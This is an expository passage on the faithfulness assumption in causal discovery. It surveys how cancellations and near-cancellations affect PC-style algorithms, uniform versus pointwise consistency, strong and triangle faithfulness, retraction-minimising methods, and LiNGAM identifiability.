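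A landing light with two switches gives a different kind of violation. The light is on if exactly one switch is up. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, the light is on half the time whether the first switch is up or down, so the light is independent of that switch. Yet flipping the switch always changes the light. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski, 2026) extends the example to three fair coins. The outcome records, with 90 percent accuracy, whether the number of heads is odd. It is independent of each coin and of each pair of coins, so a researcher can see the dependence only by looking at all three together.

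These violations depend on exact probabilities. If the second switch is up 60 percent of the time, the light is on 40 percent of the time when the first switch is up and 60 percent when it is down. A fair coin is therefore a special case of measure zero, but people choose it deliberately, for instance when they assign treatments at random.

### How likely is it that nothing confounds?

Bayesians don't need to assume faithfulness separately, because a smooth prior gives exact cancellations a probability of zero. Near-cancellations still have some probability, which Bayesians have to weigh against the probability that there is no confounding. In 1999 Robins and Wasserman debated this comparison with Clark Glymour, Peter Spirtes and Thomas Richardson.

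In the earlier example, finding no correlation in a sample of 10,000 people nearly settled the question for someone who had put the chance of no confounding at 50 percent, but not for someone who had put it at 1 percent.

Robins and Wasserman argued from experience and the number of potential confounders that in epidemiology, econometrics and the social sciences, the prior probability of no confounding should be small relative to the sample size. Suppose there are 200 potential confounders, each with an independent 5 percent chance of affecting both smoking and disease. The chance that none of them affects both is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.0035 percent. Even if a study of a million people found a correlation of exactly zero, the probability that smoking and disease are unconnected would rise only to about 3 percent. Robins and Wasserman concluded that observational studies can never reliably rule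 small effects in or out, and that even a fairly large association does not justify a causal conclusion without knowledge of the subject.

A convergence theorem supports the discovery procedures. Robins and colleagues state it for any smooth prior that gives the true graph a positive probability and stays fixed as the sample grows. A fixed prior describes a person who keeps collecting data. Robins and Wasserman use a shrinking prior, with which the Bayesian never reaches a decision. This prior describes a researcher whose sample is not yet large enough to overcome their doubts about confounding.

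Both results are correct, so the remaining disagreement is a factual one about how often two variables have no common cause that matters. That frequency surely differs between a circuit board and a survey of people's diets, and the faithfulness assumption does not help estimate it.

In 1996 the statistician David Freedman and the philosopher Paul Humphreys called the approach of Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines fatally flawed, and replies from its defenders did not change their minds. In 1999 they wrote that the theorems have no implications for samples of any realistic size. The impossibility results confirm this if "implications" means guarantees, but an algorithm without a guarantee may still do well on many real problems. Freedman and Humphreys thought the published examples pointed to failure, but only comparing the algorithms' results with known effects can settle the question.

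### Correlation instead of independence

Someone who accepts the arguments for faithfulness might still wonder why it should be the standard assumption. In *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald compare it with covariance-faithfulness, which concerns partial correlations instead of independences. Covariance-faithfulness requires the partial correlation between two variables to be zero exactly when the graph d-separates them given the variables held fixed. The two assumptions are equivalent in linear Gaussian models, but in general neither implies the other.

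One of their examples has three variables:

X₁ = N₁, X₂ = X₁ + N₂, X₃ = 2X₁ − X₂ + N₃

Suppose the errors N₁, N₂ and N₃ are independent fair coin flips worth 1 or −1, so they are non-Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. X₂ has a direct effect of −1 on X₃, but X₁ affects both in a way that makes their correlation exactly zero, so covariance-faithfulness fails. X₂ and X₃ are still dependent, because X₃ can equal 3 or −3 only when X₂ is 0. No two of the three variables are independent, whether or not the third is held fixed, so the distribution is faithful to its graph.

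A researcher who ran PC on these data with partial correlation tests would remove the line between X₂ and X₃ and then reverse the other two arrows. This researcher needs to assume covariance-faithfulness, even if they cite faithfulness. Kugler and his co-authors give another example in which covariance-faithfulness holds and faithfulness fails, so neither assumption is safer in general.

They argue that the measure-zero argument supports faithfulness and covariance-faithfulness equally, since its original form was for linear Gaussian models. This holds for the 1993 theorem, but Meek's theorem for discrete variables and the results of Boeken and colleagues are about faithfulness only. A similar argument may well work for covariance-faithfulness in many of those models, because a zero partial correlation is also an exact condition that a small change usually breaks. If so, the argument gives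 no reason to prefer either assumption, and it would equally justify any other assumption that fails only by exact coincidence.

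## What further assumption would give a guarantee?

Faithfulness excludes only exact cancellations, but the impossibility proof uses models that come arbitrarily close to one. For a single sample size to be enough for every allowed model, a researcher has to either exclude near-cancellations too or give up some of the conclusions that near-cancellations make unreliable.

### A minimum size for every dependence

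Zhang and Spirtes proposed the most direct remedy. Fix a small number λ between 0 and 1. A Gaussian distribution is λ-strong-faithful to a causal graph if, for every pair of variables and every set S of the others,

the graph does not d-separate the pair given S ⟺ |partial correlation given S| > λ

With λ = 0, the assumption is ordinary faithfulness. With λ = 0.05, it excludes the smoking model in which an effect of 0.73 produces a correlation of only 0.01. It also excludes weak arrows, because two variables joined by an arrow are never d-separated and so must have a correlation above λ.

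Under this assumption, the usual algorithms are uniformly consistent without any change. A test of whether a partial correlation is zero, like the test of a normal mean, is uniformly consistent if we don't count failures to detect non-zero values within some margin of zero. Strong faithfulness rules out non-zero partial correlations within λ of zero, so with λ as the margin, these failures cannot occur. A fixed set of variables has finitely many partial correlations, so once the sample is large enough for all the tests, the whole list of independences is probably correct.

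With four variables there are 24 tests. Suppose λ = 0.1 and the researcher declares dependence whenever the estimate is more than 0.05 from zero (on the z scale). With about 3,800 observations, each test has at most a 0.2 percent chance of error, so the chance of any error is at most 5 percent. This bound holds for every graph and every set of coefficients that the assumption allows. With λ = 0.01, the same guarantee requires about 380,000 observations.

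The proof does not assume causal sufficiency, so FCI is also uniformly consistent. If the resulting equivalence class identifies an effect, and the corresponding statistical quantity has a uniformly consistent estimator, then so does the effect.

Choosing λ is difficult. For any one graph and any smooth prior over its coefficients, a small enough λ makes the prior probability of a violation less than 1 percent, but the required sample size grows as 1/λ². A large λ may be impossible to satisfy. Zhang and Spirtes point out that if three independent variables cause a fourth, their correlations with it cannot all exceed √3/3, or about 0.58, because the squares of the correlations add up to at most 1. With ten independent causes, the limit is about 0.32.

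### Small correlation, small effect

Most researchers would not mind missing a tiny effect. Zhang and Spirtes therefore offered a second assumption, the k-constraint, which allows weak arrows. If an arrow joins two variables and has the coefficient μ, then whatever else is held fixed,

|partial correlation| ≥ k·|μ|

for some fixed k above zero. A correlation of 0.01 is acceptable if the coefficient is 0.02 but not, with k = 0.1, if it is 0.73. In other words, a small correlation indicates a small direct effect.

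This is more plausible than strong faithfulness, but it isn't enough for the usual algorithms. Suppose that in the four-variable graph, X1 and X2 cause X3 with coefficients of only 0.01, and X3 causes X4 with a coefficient of 0.5. In a rival model, X1, X2 and X4 are independent causes of X3, with coefficients of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.5. Both models satisfy the k-constraint with k = 0.1, but X3 has an effect of 0.5 on X4 in the original and none in the rival. Their correlations are the same except that X1 and X2 each have a correlation of 0.005 with X4 in the original and zero in the rival. Detecting a correlation that small takes about 314,000 observations.

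The problem is that we infer a strong arrow's direction from weak ones. The effect of X1 on X3 may not matter in itself, but that arrow is part of the only evidence that X3 causes X4 and not the reverse. As the arrow weakens, the evidence disappears, even though the effect of X3 on X4 stays at 0.5. Zhang and Spirtes proved that under the k-constraint, no uniformly consistent test is guaranteed to accept the true non-zero effect whenever the original graph is correct, so any such test must sometimes return "no conclusion".

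The modified algorithm first checks that X1 and X2 are each correlated strongly enough with X3. The researcher picks a threshold for each correlation, say 0.1, and the algorithm returns "no conclusion" if either correlation is below its threshold in the data. This in effect builds part of strong faithfulness into the algorithm, but the researcher can use the data to check whether the arrows into X3 are strong instead of assuming it. The algorithm therefore reaches a conclusion less often than the original, and it also needs causal sufficiency. If a hidden variable might affect both X1 and X4, no non-trivial uniformly consistent test exists in this example even under the k-constraint.

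### More variables than observations

Geneticists often have far more variables than observations. To cover such cases, Kalisch and Bühlmann let the graph grow with the sample size n. They proved that PC still converges under four conditions:

- The distribution is Gaussian and faithful to the graph at every n.
- The number of variables grows no faster than some power of n. Any power will do.
- The largest number of neighbours that any variable has grows no faster than n^(1−b), for some b above 0 and at most 1.
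- Every non-zero partial correlation is at least cₙ in absolute value, where cₙ shrinks no faster than n^(−d) for some d between 0 and b/2. All of them also stay below some fixed number less than 1.

The last condition is strong faithfulness with a λ that may shrink as the sample grows, at a rate that depends on how sparse the graph is. If the number of neighbours stays bounded (b = 1), the smallest correlation can shrink almost as fast as 1/√n. If the number of neighbours grows like √n, the smallest correlation has to shrink more slowly than n^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, the smallest correlation allowed at 10,000 observations is about 0.01 in the first case and about 0.1 in the second.

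Under these conditions, the chance of a mistake is of the order of exp(−Cn^(1−2d)). Maathuis and colleagues explain that, together, sparsity and faithfulness mean that PC doesn't have to estimate partial correlations that hold many variables fixed. The significance level in the proof puts the cut-off halfway between zero and cₙ, as the four-variable calculation put it halfway between zero and λ. In practice, researchers can't set that level because they don't know cₙ.

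### How often strong faithfulness fails

Near-cancellations, unlike exact ones, take up volume in the space of possible coefficients. To measure how much, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, drew every coefficient uniformly between −1 and 1 and gave every error a variance of 1. A draw violates strong faithfulness if at least one partial correlation that the graph does not force to zero is no larger than λ in absolute value.

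Three variables are enough to see where the volume comes from. Let X1 cause X2 and X3, and let X2 cause X3, with coefficients a₁₂, a₁₃ and a₂₃. The graph entails no independences, so all six covariances (one for each pair, with and without the third variable held fixed) have to stay away from zero. Three of them are zero only if one of the coefficients is. The other three are zero when

a₁₃ = −a₁₂a₂₃, a₁₂ = a₁₃a₂₃, or a₂₃ + a₁₂a₁₃ + a₁₂²a₂₃ = 0

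Each equation describes a curved surface inside the cube of possible coefficients, and strong faithfulness removes a slab around every surface. With more variables and more arrows, there are more surfaces and they bend more, so the slabs fill more of the cube. Somebody who knew the time order of the variables would only have to worry about the three coefficients themselves, because the rest of the problem comes from not knowing that order.

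For some families of graphs, Uhler and colleagues proved lower bounds on the share of coefficients that violate the assumption. Their formulas give the following for ten variables:

| Graph | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, with one path between any two variables | at least 61% | at least 9% | at least 1% |
| Single ring | at least 99% | at least 37% | at least 4% |
| One variable affects another through eight intermediaries | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | at least 64% |

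They also simulated random graphs with 3, 5 and 10 variables, drawing 10,000 graphs for each average number of neighbours. With ten variables and an average of two neighbours each, nearly all the models violated strong faithfulness at λ = 0.1, about 90 percent did at λ = 0.01, and about 70 percent did at λ = 0.001. These shares rose with more variables or more arrows. Detecting a correlation of 0.001 takes 7.85 million observations, so even a researcher with that much data could not rely on the assumption for a small, sparse graph.

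To test whether most of these failures involve effects too small to matter, Uhler and colleagues kept every coefficient at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 away from zero. This helped a great deal for trees, where a correlation can vanish only if some coefficient does. It helped less for rings and hardly at all for the graph with many intermediaries, where large effects can offset each other in many ways.

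There are two reasons to take the percentages less literally. First, they assume coefficients drawn uniformly from a cube, which is not how real coefficients are distributed. Violations would be more common if coefficients clustered near zero, and rarer if they were near −1 or 1. Second, ten variables have 11,520 partial correlations, and a single small one counts as a violation even if it does no damage. For example, the four-variable graph with coefficients of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 narrowly fails at λ = 0.1 because X1 and X2 have a partial correlation of −0.099 given X4, even though PC never tests that correlation.

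A restricted version of the assumption covers only pairs with an arrow between them and pairs with a common neighbour, and holds fixed at most as many variables as the largest number of neighbours any variable has. PC can hardly work without this restricted version. Restricting the assumption lowers the bound from 37 to about 25 percent for the ring of ten variables at λ = 0.01, but doesn't change it for the graph with eight intermediaries. Uhler and colleagues thought it rather unrealistic to expect PC to converge with many more variables than observations, unless the distribution of the coefficients is far from uniform. A penalised likelihood method doesn't need strong faithfulness, but it requires coefficients to have a minimum size, and they left open how the two conditions compare.

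The same pattern appears outside linear models. In *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025), Olko and colleagues studied discovery methods that use neural networks to fit non-linear effects. On random graphs, the share of strong-faithful distributions again fell rapidly as the graphs became larger and denser, and violations limited both the accuracy of the methods and how quickly they improved with more data. According to *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, this is partly because a variable with many causes tends to have a smaller partial correlation with each. In many simulated benchmarks, the variance of the variables also rises along the causal order, which reveals the order. Rescaling the variables, a standard fix, removes that clue, but the paper warns that it also confines the coefficients to a region closer to the unfaithful models.

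### Leaving some arrows undecided

Strong faithfulness has to be so demanding because it supports recovering the whole equivalence class. A method that may leave some arrows undecided can rely on a weaker assumption.

Ramsey, Zhang and Spirtes (2006), in *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference*, distinguish two consequences of faithfulness. Under adjacency-faithfulness, two variables joined by an arrow are never independent, whatever other variables are conditioned on. This justifies deleting the line between two variables found to be independent. Orientation-faithfulness concerns trios X—Y—Z with no arrow between X and Z. It requires that the conditioning sets that make X and Z independent either all contain Y or all omit it, which justifies PC's shortcut for finding colliders.

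Suppose that X1 affects X4 only through X2 and X3, and that X2 also affects X3:

X2 = 0.5·X1 + error, X3 = −0.5·X1 + 0.4·X2 + error, X4 = 0.3·X2 + 0.5·X3 + error

X1 contributes 0.15 to X4 through X2 alone, 0.10 through X2 and then X3, and −0.25 through X3 alone. The total is zero, so X1 and X4 are independent. They are also independent given X2 and X3 together, as the graph entails.

PC finds that X1 and X4 are independent with nothing held fixed, removes the line between them, and stops testing the pair. Because X2 and X3 were not held fixed, it treats both as colliders and draws arrows into them from X4. A researcher would conclude that X4 causes X2 and X3, when in fact they cause X4. Conservative PC continues testing and finds that X1 and X4 are independent given one set that contains X2 and another that doesn't, so it marks the trio X1—X2—X4 as ambiguous. It marks X1—X3—X4 as ambiguous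 for the same reason. Marking them as ambiguous is justified because a model in which X4 does cause X2 and X3 could produce the same distribution through a different cancellation.

Given a perfect list of independences, the Markov assumption and adjacency-faithfulness are enough to guarantee that any claim conservative PC makes is correct. If orientation-faithfulness also holds, conservative PC gives the same answer as PC. Spirtes and Zhang add that in the original tests it was more accurate than PC and not much slower.

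Some cancellations can't be detected. Suppose A affects F through two chains, A → B → C → F and A → D → E → F, whose contributions cancel. A and F have no arrow between them and no neighbour in common, so they belong to no trio that the algorithm examines. *Foundations of Causal Discovery on Groups of Variables* (2023) describes violations of this kind, which satisfy both of the weaker assumptions. The undetected cancellation doesn't make the algorithm's answer wrong, because the answer doesn't depend on whether A and F are independent.

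### Cancellations that leave a trace

A violation of faithfulness is detectable if no causal graph is faithful to the resulting distribution. The violation in the ambiguous example above is detectable. X1 and X4 are independent both unconditionally and given X2 and X3 together, but dependent given either X2 or X3 alone. No graph on these four variables entails that combination.

Testing the finished graph can reveal that PC wrongly deleted a line. Suppose A → B → C → D has coefficients of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, which give A an effect of 0.2 on D along this path, and A also affects D directly with a coefficient of −0.2. The two effects cancel, so A and D are independent and PC deletes the line between them. The remaining chain, A—B—C—D without colliders, entails that A and D are independent given B. But their partial correlation given B is about −0.18 in the population. With about 240 observations,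 a researcher who tests whether the graph satisfies the Markov assumption would usually detect this correlation and find that something is missing.

When the thermostat cancels the effect of an open window on temperature, the resulting independences are exactly those of a graph in which window and temperature are independent causes of the heating. That graph satisfies both the Markov and faithfulness assumptions, so no check on the data can show that it is wrong.

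In the thermostat example, an arrow connects each pair of the three variables. Spirtes and Zhang call such a trio a triangle, and they had proved earlier that undetectable violations of faithfulness require a cancellation inside one. Their triangle-faithfulness assumption rules out only these cancellations. Suppose X, Y and Z form a triangle. If Y is not a collider between X and Z, then X and Z must be dependent given any set of other variables that excludes Y. If Y is a collider, they must be dependent given any set that includes Y. Combined with the Markov assumption and the requirement that the true graph has no superfluous arrows, triangle-faithfulness makes every remaining violation detectable.

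Their "very conservative" version of SGS uses this. It treats a missing line as only apparently missing, because a cancellation might have hidden an arrow. After marking the ambiguous trios, it lists every equivalence class that would settle them and tests whether each class satisfies the Markov assumption. If all do, the missing lines really are missing. Otherwise, most of those lines stay in doubt. The number of classes to test can double with each ambiguous trio.

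### Missing only the small effects

Triangle-faithfulness excludes only exact cancellations, so it gives pointwise, not uniform, consistency. Spirtes and Zhang obtain a uniform guarantee by adding the idea behind the k-constraint. Under k-triangle-faithfulness, the partial correlations that triangle-faithfulness requires to be non-zero must be at least k times the size of the coefficient on the arrow between X and Z.

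This assumption is weaker than strong faithfulness because it restricts only triangles and sets no minimum size for coefficients, but it still excludes some models that might be true. Suppose a researcher has measured the confounder Z in the smoking model, with a = 0.9 and c = −0.8, but does not know the time order. Smoking, disease and Z form a triangle. With k = 0.1, the correlation between smoking and disease must be at least a tenth of the effect, which by itself excludes effects between about 0.65 and 0.80 for this confounder. An effect of 0.6 produces a correlation of −0.12, which a study of a few hundred people would usually detect. All three variables are then dependent on one another and the directions are unknown, so the right answer is "unknown" instead of "no effect". A much smaller effect, such as 0.1, could produce a correlation of only 0.01 in some models. A study of a few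 thousand people would probably miss it, but the resulting error would be only 0.1.

The uniform guarantee also requires linear, Gaussian data with no unmeasured confounders. The number of variables must stay fixed, no partial correlation may come too close to 1 or −1, and each variable must keep at least a share J of its variance when all the others are held fixed.

The procedure starts with a sample version of conservative SGS, which has a setting L. It labels Y a collider between X and Z only if it finds X and Z independent given some set without Y and dependent given every set with Y, and the partial correlations given the sets with Y differ by about L or more from the one that appears to be zero. In the four-variable graph with coefficients of 0.6, holding X3 fixed changes the correlation between X1 and X2 from 0 to −0.56, so the trio easily meets this requirement. With coefficients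 of 0.01, the correlation changes to only −0.0001, so the trio stays ambiguous and can't be used to direct the arrow between X3 and X4. A larger L reduces errors but produces more "unknown" answers.

The procedure then runs the check on the Markov assumption. If the graph fails, the procedure returns "unknown" for every coefficient. If the graph passes, the procedure estimates the coefficient of each missing arrow as zero. When all of a variable's arrows have directions, it also regresses that variable on its direct causes to estimate the other coefficients.

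A graph that passes may still lack some arrows, but the proof shows that these are probably weak. An arrow with coefficient b produces a partial correlation of at least |b|√J after controlling for the right set of other variables. If J = 0.25, an arrow with a coefficient of 0.2 produces a partial correlation of at least 0.1, which a few thousand observations will almost certainly reveal. Omitting weak arrows causes only small errors in their own coefficients and in the regressions. So for any δ, the worst-case chance that some reported coefficient is off by more than δ goes to zero as the sample grows.

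This avoids the impossibility result partly because its guarantee is weaker. Spirtes and Zhang doubt that any method could find the whole equivalence class with a uniform guarantee unless it assumed something like strong faithfulness. They don't count "unknown" or a small missed effect as an error, and some graphs will only ever produce "unknown". The procedure is also slower than PC, and it holds larger sets of variables fixed, which weakens the tests.

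They did not know whether k-triangle-faithfulness is likely to fail when there are many variables. Shuyan Wang's thesis, *Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning* (2023), uses mathematical bounds and simulations to compare how often the linear Gaussian version of the assumption and strong faithfulness fail. Wang also generalised the assumption to distributions of any form and proved that a modified discovery algorithm is uniformly consistent under the general version.

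### Limiting false discoveries

The guarantee in *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) is narrower still. It covers only false claims of dependence, and this restriction allows an explicit bound at a finite sample size.

PC and conservative PC can both keep a line they should delete. Suppose X1 causes X2, and both cause X3 and X4, which have no arrow between them. Suppose also that the direct effect of X1 on X3 cancels its effect through X2, and likewise for X4. PC then deletes the lines from X1 to X3 and X4. To find that X3 and X4 are independent, it would have to hold both X1 and X2 fixed. But it only holds neighbours of X3 or X4 fixed, and X1 is no longer a neighbour of either, so it keeps a false line between X3 and X4.

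The m-conservative PC algorithm chooses differently which variables to hold fixed. It starts with an undirected graph that joins two variables if they are dependent given all the others. For each pair, it then tests for independence given every set of variables within m steps of one member of the pair. It keeps the line between them only if every test rejects independence, at a significance level adjusted for the number of pairs. It then marks colliders as conservative PC does, with extra rules that label trios ambiguous when results contradict each other.

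For this to work, causes must not be too far from their effects in the undirected graph. The graph omits an arrow when its two variables are independent given all the others. This can happen if they have a common effect, because holding that effect fixed creates a dependence that may cancel the one due to the arrow. The necessary condition, m-connected-collider faithfulness, is that no m or more of these missing arrows all lead out from a single starting variable. With m = 1, no arrows can be missing, which is already a weaker requirement than triangle-faithfulness. The condition weakens further as m increases, until it excludes nothing.

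The false discovery rate is the number of false discoveries divided by the number of lines in the output. To count the false discoveries, Jahn and colleagues ask how few lines one would have to delete before the output no longer entailed any dependence that the true graph does not. A false collider can therefore count as well as a false line. In linear Gaussian models without unmeasured confounders, and with valid tests at significance level α, the expected false discovery rate is at most

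(Δ + 1)α + p

Here Δ is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has in the true graph, and p is the chance that the estimated undirected graph omits a line it should contain. If Δ = 4, α = 0.01 and p = 0.05, the bound is 5 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.10, so on average at most a tenth of the lines are false discoveries. The bound is weaker at α = 0.1, the level Jahn and colleagues used to compare the algorithms on unfaithful models. With Δ = 4, it is then at least 0.5.

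In 1,000 random models with ten variables, apparent violations of ordinary faithfulness were very common in samples, while violations of the paper's condition with m = 2 were rare. But a larger m can greatly increase the number of tests, and the running time also grows exponentially with the number of ambiguous trios. Even with m = 1, which the paper recommends, the algorithm did not finish within five minutes on any of ten data sets with 25 variables and an average of five neighbours per variable.

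The bound does not limit missed arrows. An algorithm that returned no lines would have a false discovery rate of zero. When trios are ambiguous, the output represents several graphs, and the bound applies to the one with the fewest false discoveries.

Keeping p small also brings back the assumption that dependences have a minimum strength. No method can keep p small at a given sample size if the partial correlations it has to detect may be arbitrarily weak. With a large enough m, the algorithm runs every possible test (11,520 for ten variables) and needs no faithfulness assumption, because keeping a line relies only on the Markov assumption. Faithfulness was needed for deleting lines, but a wrong deletion carries no penalty here.

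The bound also does not cover every wrong arrow. In a linear Gaussian version of the thermostat example, the condition holds even with m = 1. Given a perfect list of independences, the algorithm deletes the line between window and temperature and draws arrows from both into the heating. The true graph has an arrow between every pair and so entails no independences, so no graph on these three variables can entail a dependence that the true graph lacks. The false discovery rate is therefore zero, even though the arrow between heating and temperature points the wrong way.

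## Is there a useful standard between the two kinds of consistency?

The guarantees so far came from assuming more about the strength of dependences or from not counting some mistakes. Another approach is to look for a guarantee weaker than a known sample size but stronger than eventual convergence. Its value would depend on how badly a pointwise consistent method can behave before it converges, and in linear Gaussian and discrete models it can behave very badly.

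### An arrow that keeps turning round

Suppose that Z causes Y, that both cause X, and that a fourth variable, W, has a tiny effect on X:

Y = 0.5·Z + error, X = 0.66·Y − 0.32·Z + 0.01·W + error

The errors are Gaussian, every variable has variance 1, and X has no effect on Y. The correlation between X and Y is 0.5, but the correlation between X and Z is only 0.66 × 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.01.

With 1,000 observations and a significance level of 0.001, the PC algorithm will almost never detect a correlation of 0.01 between X and Z. They then look independent, and both are clearly correlated with Y, so PC treats Y as a collider and draws X → Y ← Z. About 99 percent of the time, a researcher would conclude that X has an effect of 0.5 on Y.

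With a million observations, PC detects that X is correlated with both Z and W. Since W is correlated with X but not with Y, X must be a collider between W and Y, so PC draws W → X ← Y. This reverses the arrow between X and Y, and the estimated effect of X on Y drops to zero.

In this case zero is correct, but the researcher can't be sure of that. A model in which X does affect Y can produce almost the same data. In that model, the correlation between W and Y is 0.0001 instead of zero, and a fifth variable has an effect of 0.0001 on Y. If that model is true, PC will very probably conclude from 1,000 observations that X causes Y, from a million that Y causes X, and from ten billion that X causes Y again.

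Kelly and Mayo-Wilson's flipping theorem shows that this also happens with methods other than PC, including those that use BIC scores or Bayesian posterior probabilities. They assume that the true distribution is faithful to some causal graph, that it may be any linear Gaussian distribution (or any discrete one), and that the method is consistent for the direction of the arrow between X and Y. If the graph that currently looks right leaves k of the measured variables unconnected to anything, some distribution almost indistinguishable from the current one will make the method reverse its conclusion about the arrow k times. The method reaches each conclusion along the way with a probability as close to 1 as we like. This can happen even when X and Y are strongly correlated. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson regard the limit of k reversals as a formality, because researchers can always measure more variables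 that have no noticeable correlation with the ones they have.

### The proof

Hypothesis A approximates hypothesis B if, for every distribution B allows, A allows distributions as close to it as we like. For example, "the mean is not zero" approximates "the mean is zero". The proof uses a chain of hypotheses in which each approximates the one before it.

1. Start with a distribution P₀ in which X causes Y. Because the method is consistent, there is a sample size n₀ at which it returns "X causes Y" with probability above 0.99.
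2. A small enough change to P₀ barely affects the probabilities of samples of size n₀, so the same is true of every distribution close to P₀. Choose one of these, P₁, in which Y causes X.
3. The method is also consistent at P₁, so at some larger sample size n₁ it returns "Y causes X" with probability above 0.99.
4. This too holds for every distribution close enough to P₁. Choose P₂, in which X causes Y again, so close to P₁ that it is also still close to P₀, and continue in the same way.

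The last distribution in the chain is close enough to all the earlier ones to produce every reversal in turn. Each sample size can be as large as we like, so a conclusion that has held for a million observations can still be reversed.

We still need to show that the chain exists. In linear Gaussian and discrete models, a graph that entails fewer independences can always approximate one that entails more, since the additional dependences can be arbitrarily weak. Suppose the current graph contains X → Y. If we add arrows until every pair of connected variables is joined by an arrow, the graph entails no independences among these variables, so the arrow between X and Y can point either way. We can then point it at X and add a weak arrow to X from one of the unconnected variables. This makes X an unshielded collider between that variable and Y, which fixes the direction as Y → X. Each reversal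 uses up one unconnected variable, which is why the limit is k.

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson also simulated the flips. They fixed the coefficients of a linear Gaussian model in which X causes Y, drew 100 samples at each of many sample sizes, and ran four algorithms: PC, conservative PC, FCI and GES. In theory, the algorithms should find X → Y, then Y → X, then X → Y again as the sample size grows. PC, conservative PC and FCI frequently did so. GES stopped finding the true direction but was slower to switch to the false one until the researchers adjusted a few coefficients, setting two of them to about −0.025 and 0.005.

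### Changing one's mind as little as possible

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson argue that if every consistent method must sometimes reverse itself, the best methods are those that do so no more than necessary. They measure retractions by adding up every drop in the probability that the method gives each answer as the sample grows. If the probability that it answers "X causes Y" falls from 0.99 to 0.01, that counts as 0.98 of a retraction.

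This standard favours simple graphs, and the question of whether a mean is exactly zero shows why. A researcher who answers "zero" until the data show otherwise may have to retract once. A researcher who starts with "not zero" may have to retract twice, because a consistent method must eventually switch to "zero" if the data keep looking as though the mean is zero, and must switch back if more data reveal a tiny non-zero mean. The Ockham efficiency theorem generalises the argument. Among methods that converge, those that always choose the simplest theory compatible with the data so far have the fewest retractions in the worst case. A causal graph is simpler if it entails fewer dependences. Mayo-Wilson and Kelly (2010), in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, extended the result to methods that choose partly at random.

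In the simulations, conservative PC and GES came close to the minimum of two retractions, while PC and FCI made an extra one. At around 10,000 observations, PC failed to detect a dependence between X and another variable about a third of the time. It inferred a collider from this and drew X → Y, although a graph with Y → X was equally simple and fitted the data as well. Conservative PC avoided this because it makes further checks before it accepts a collider. But X → Y was the true direction, so PC was penalized for reaching the right answer too early. The number of retractions therefore doesn't measure how often a method is right at a given sample size.

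Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, raises a more general form of this worry. People use theories to make predictions now, and a proof that favoring the simplest theory leads to the truth with the fewest changes of mind gives them no reason to expect those predictions to be accurate. Passengers who board an aircraft tomorrow, for example, rely on aerodynamics being accurate tomorrow. This problem is deeper than the objection that avoiding changes of mind is merely convenient and has nothing to do with truth. Fitzpatrick thinks Kelly can answer that objection, because the aim is to reach true beliefs by the most direct route.

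Kelly could reply that nobody has solved the problem of induction, so nobody can offer more than efficiency. Fitzpatrick agrees that nobody has a full solution, but says that an account of scientific method that gives no confidence in predictions has not solved the problem it was meant to solve. For interventions, this objection seems right. A health authority with 1,000 observations from the first model above would learn that X → Y ← Z is the simplest graph that fits. If it then paid to change X, Y would stay the same. Knowing that other consistent methods would also have to change their answers at some point would be little help to the authority.

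### How the shape of the noise reveals direction

The flips are possible only because models with opposite arrows can produce indistinguishable data. They cannot do so when the equations are linear, the errors are non-Gaussian, and there are no unmeasured confounders.

Let X and N be independent, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let Y = X + N. A researcher who sees only X and Y can fit a straight line to predict either one from the other. The line that predicts Y from X has a slope of 1, and its error is N, which has the same spread whatever the value of X.

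The line that predicts X from Y has a slope of 0.5, so the unexplained part is X − Y/2. If Y is 0, X can be anywhere between −1 and 1, and so can the unexplained part. If Y is 1, X must be between 0 and 1, so the unexplained part is between −0.5 and 0.5. If Y is 1.8, the unexplained part is between −0.1 and 0.1. The unexplained part is uncorrelated with Y but depends on it. If Y caused X through a linear equation with an independent error, the spread would be the same for every value of Y, so X must cause Y.

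When X and N are Gaussian, this trace disappears. The unexplained part equals (X − N)/2, which is independent of X + N when the two variances are equal, so both directions fit perfectly. Only Gaussian variables behave this way, because the Darmois–Skitovich theorem of 1953 states that if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian.

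In 2006 Shohei Shimizu and colleagues used the same idea to show that the population distribution determines the whole causal graph, including the direction of every arrow. They assumed linear equations, no loops, independent non-Gaussian errors and no unmeasured confounders. Models that meet these assumptions are called LiNGAM, for "linear non-Gaussian acyclic model".

The result does not need faithfulness. Take the thermostat that exactly offsets an open window:

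heating = 2·window + timer, temperature = −4·window + 2·heating + error

The window cancels out, leaving temperature = 2·timer + error. In the wrong graph that PC finds, the window and the temperature both cause the heating. For that graph to be right, the part of the heating that they don't explain would have to be independent of the temperature. But that part and the temperature are both weighted sums of the timer and the error, so by the theorem they can be independent only if the timer and the error are both Gaussian. If either is not Gaussian, a researcher who knows that the equations are linear can detect the mistake.

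### Limiting errors without knowing when an answer will come

Identifiability does not guarantee a reliable method, so Conor Mayo-Wilson and Konstantin Genin asked what can be learned from samples in these models. As Genin reports, they proved in 2020 that the direction of an arrow is statistically decidable. This means that for any error bound, say 5 percent, some method converges on the true direction. At every sample size, that method has less than a 5 percent chance of returning the wrong direction, not counting "no conclusion" as wrong.

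An example with two coins shows how this can work when no sample size is enough for every case. Suppose we know that exactly one of the coins is biased, but not by how much. We toss both, and name one as biased only once a strict test has rejected the hypothesis that it is fair. The chance of naming the fair coin stays small throughout. But if the bias is one in a million, we may have to toss for a very long time, and we can't work out in advance how long.

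The theorem assumes everything that Shimizu and colleagues did, and that the variables have a continuous distribution and the coefficients are below some fixed limit. The limit can be enormous (Genin suggests the number of particles in the universe). The researcher must also assume that there is an arrow between the two variables, so only its direction is unknown.

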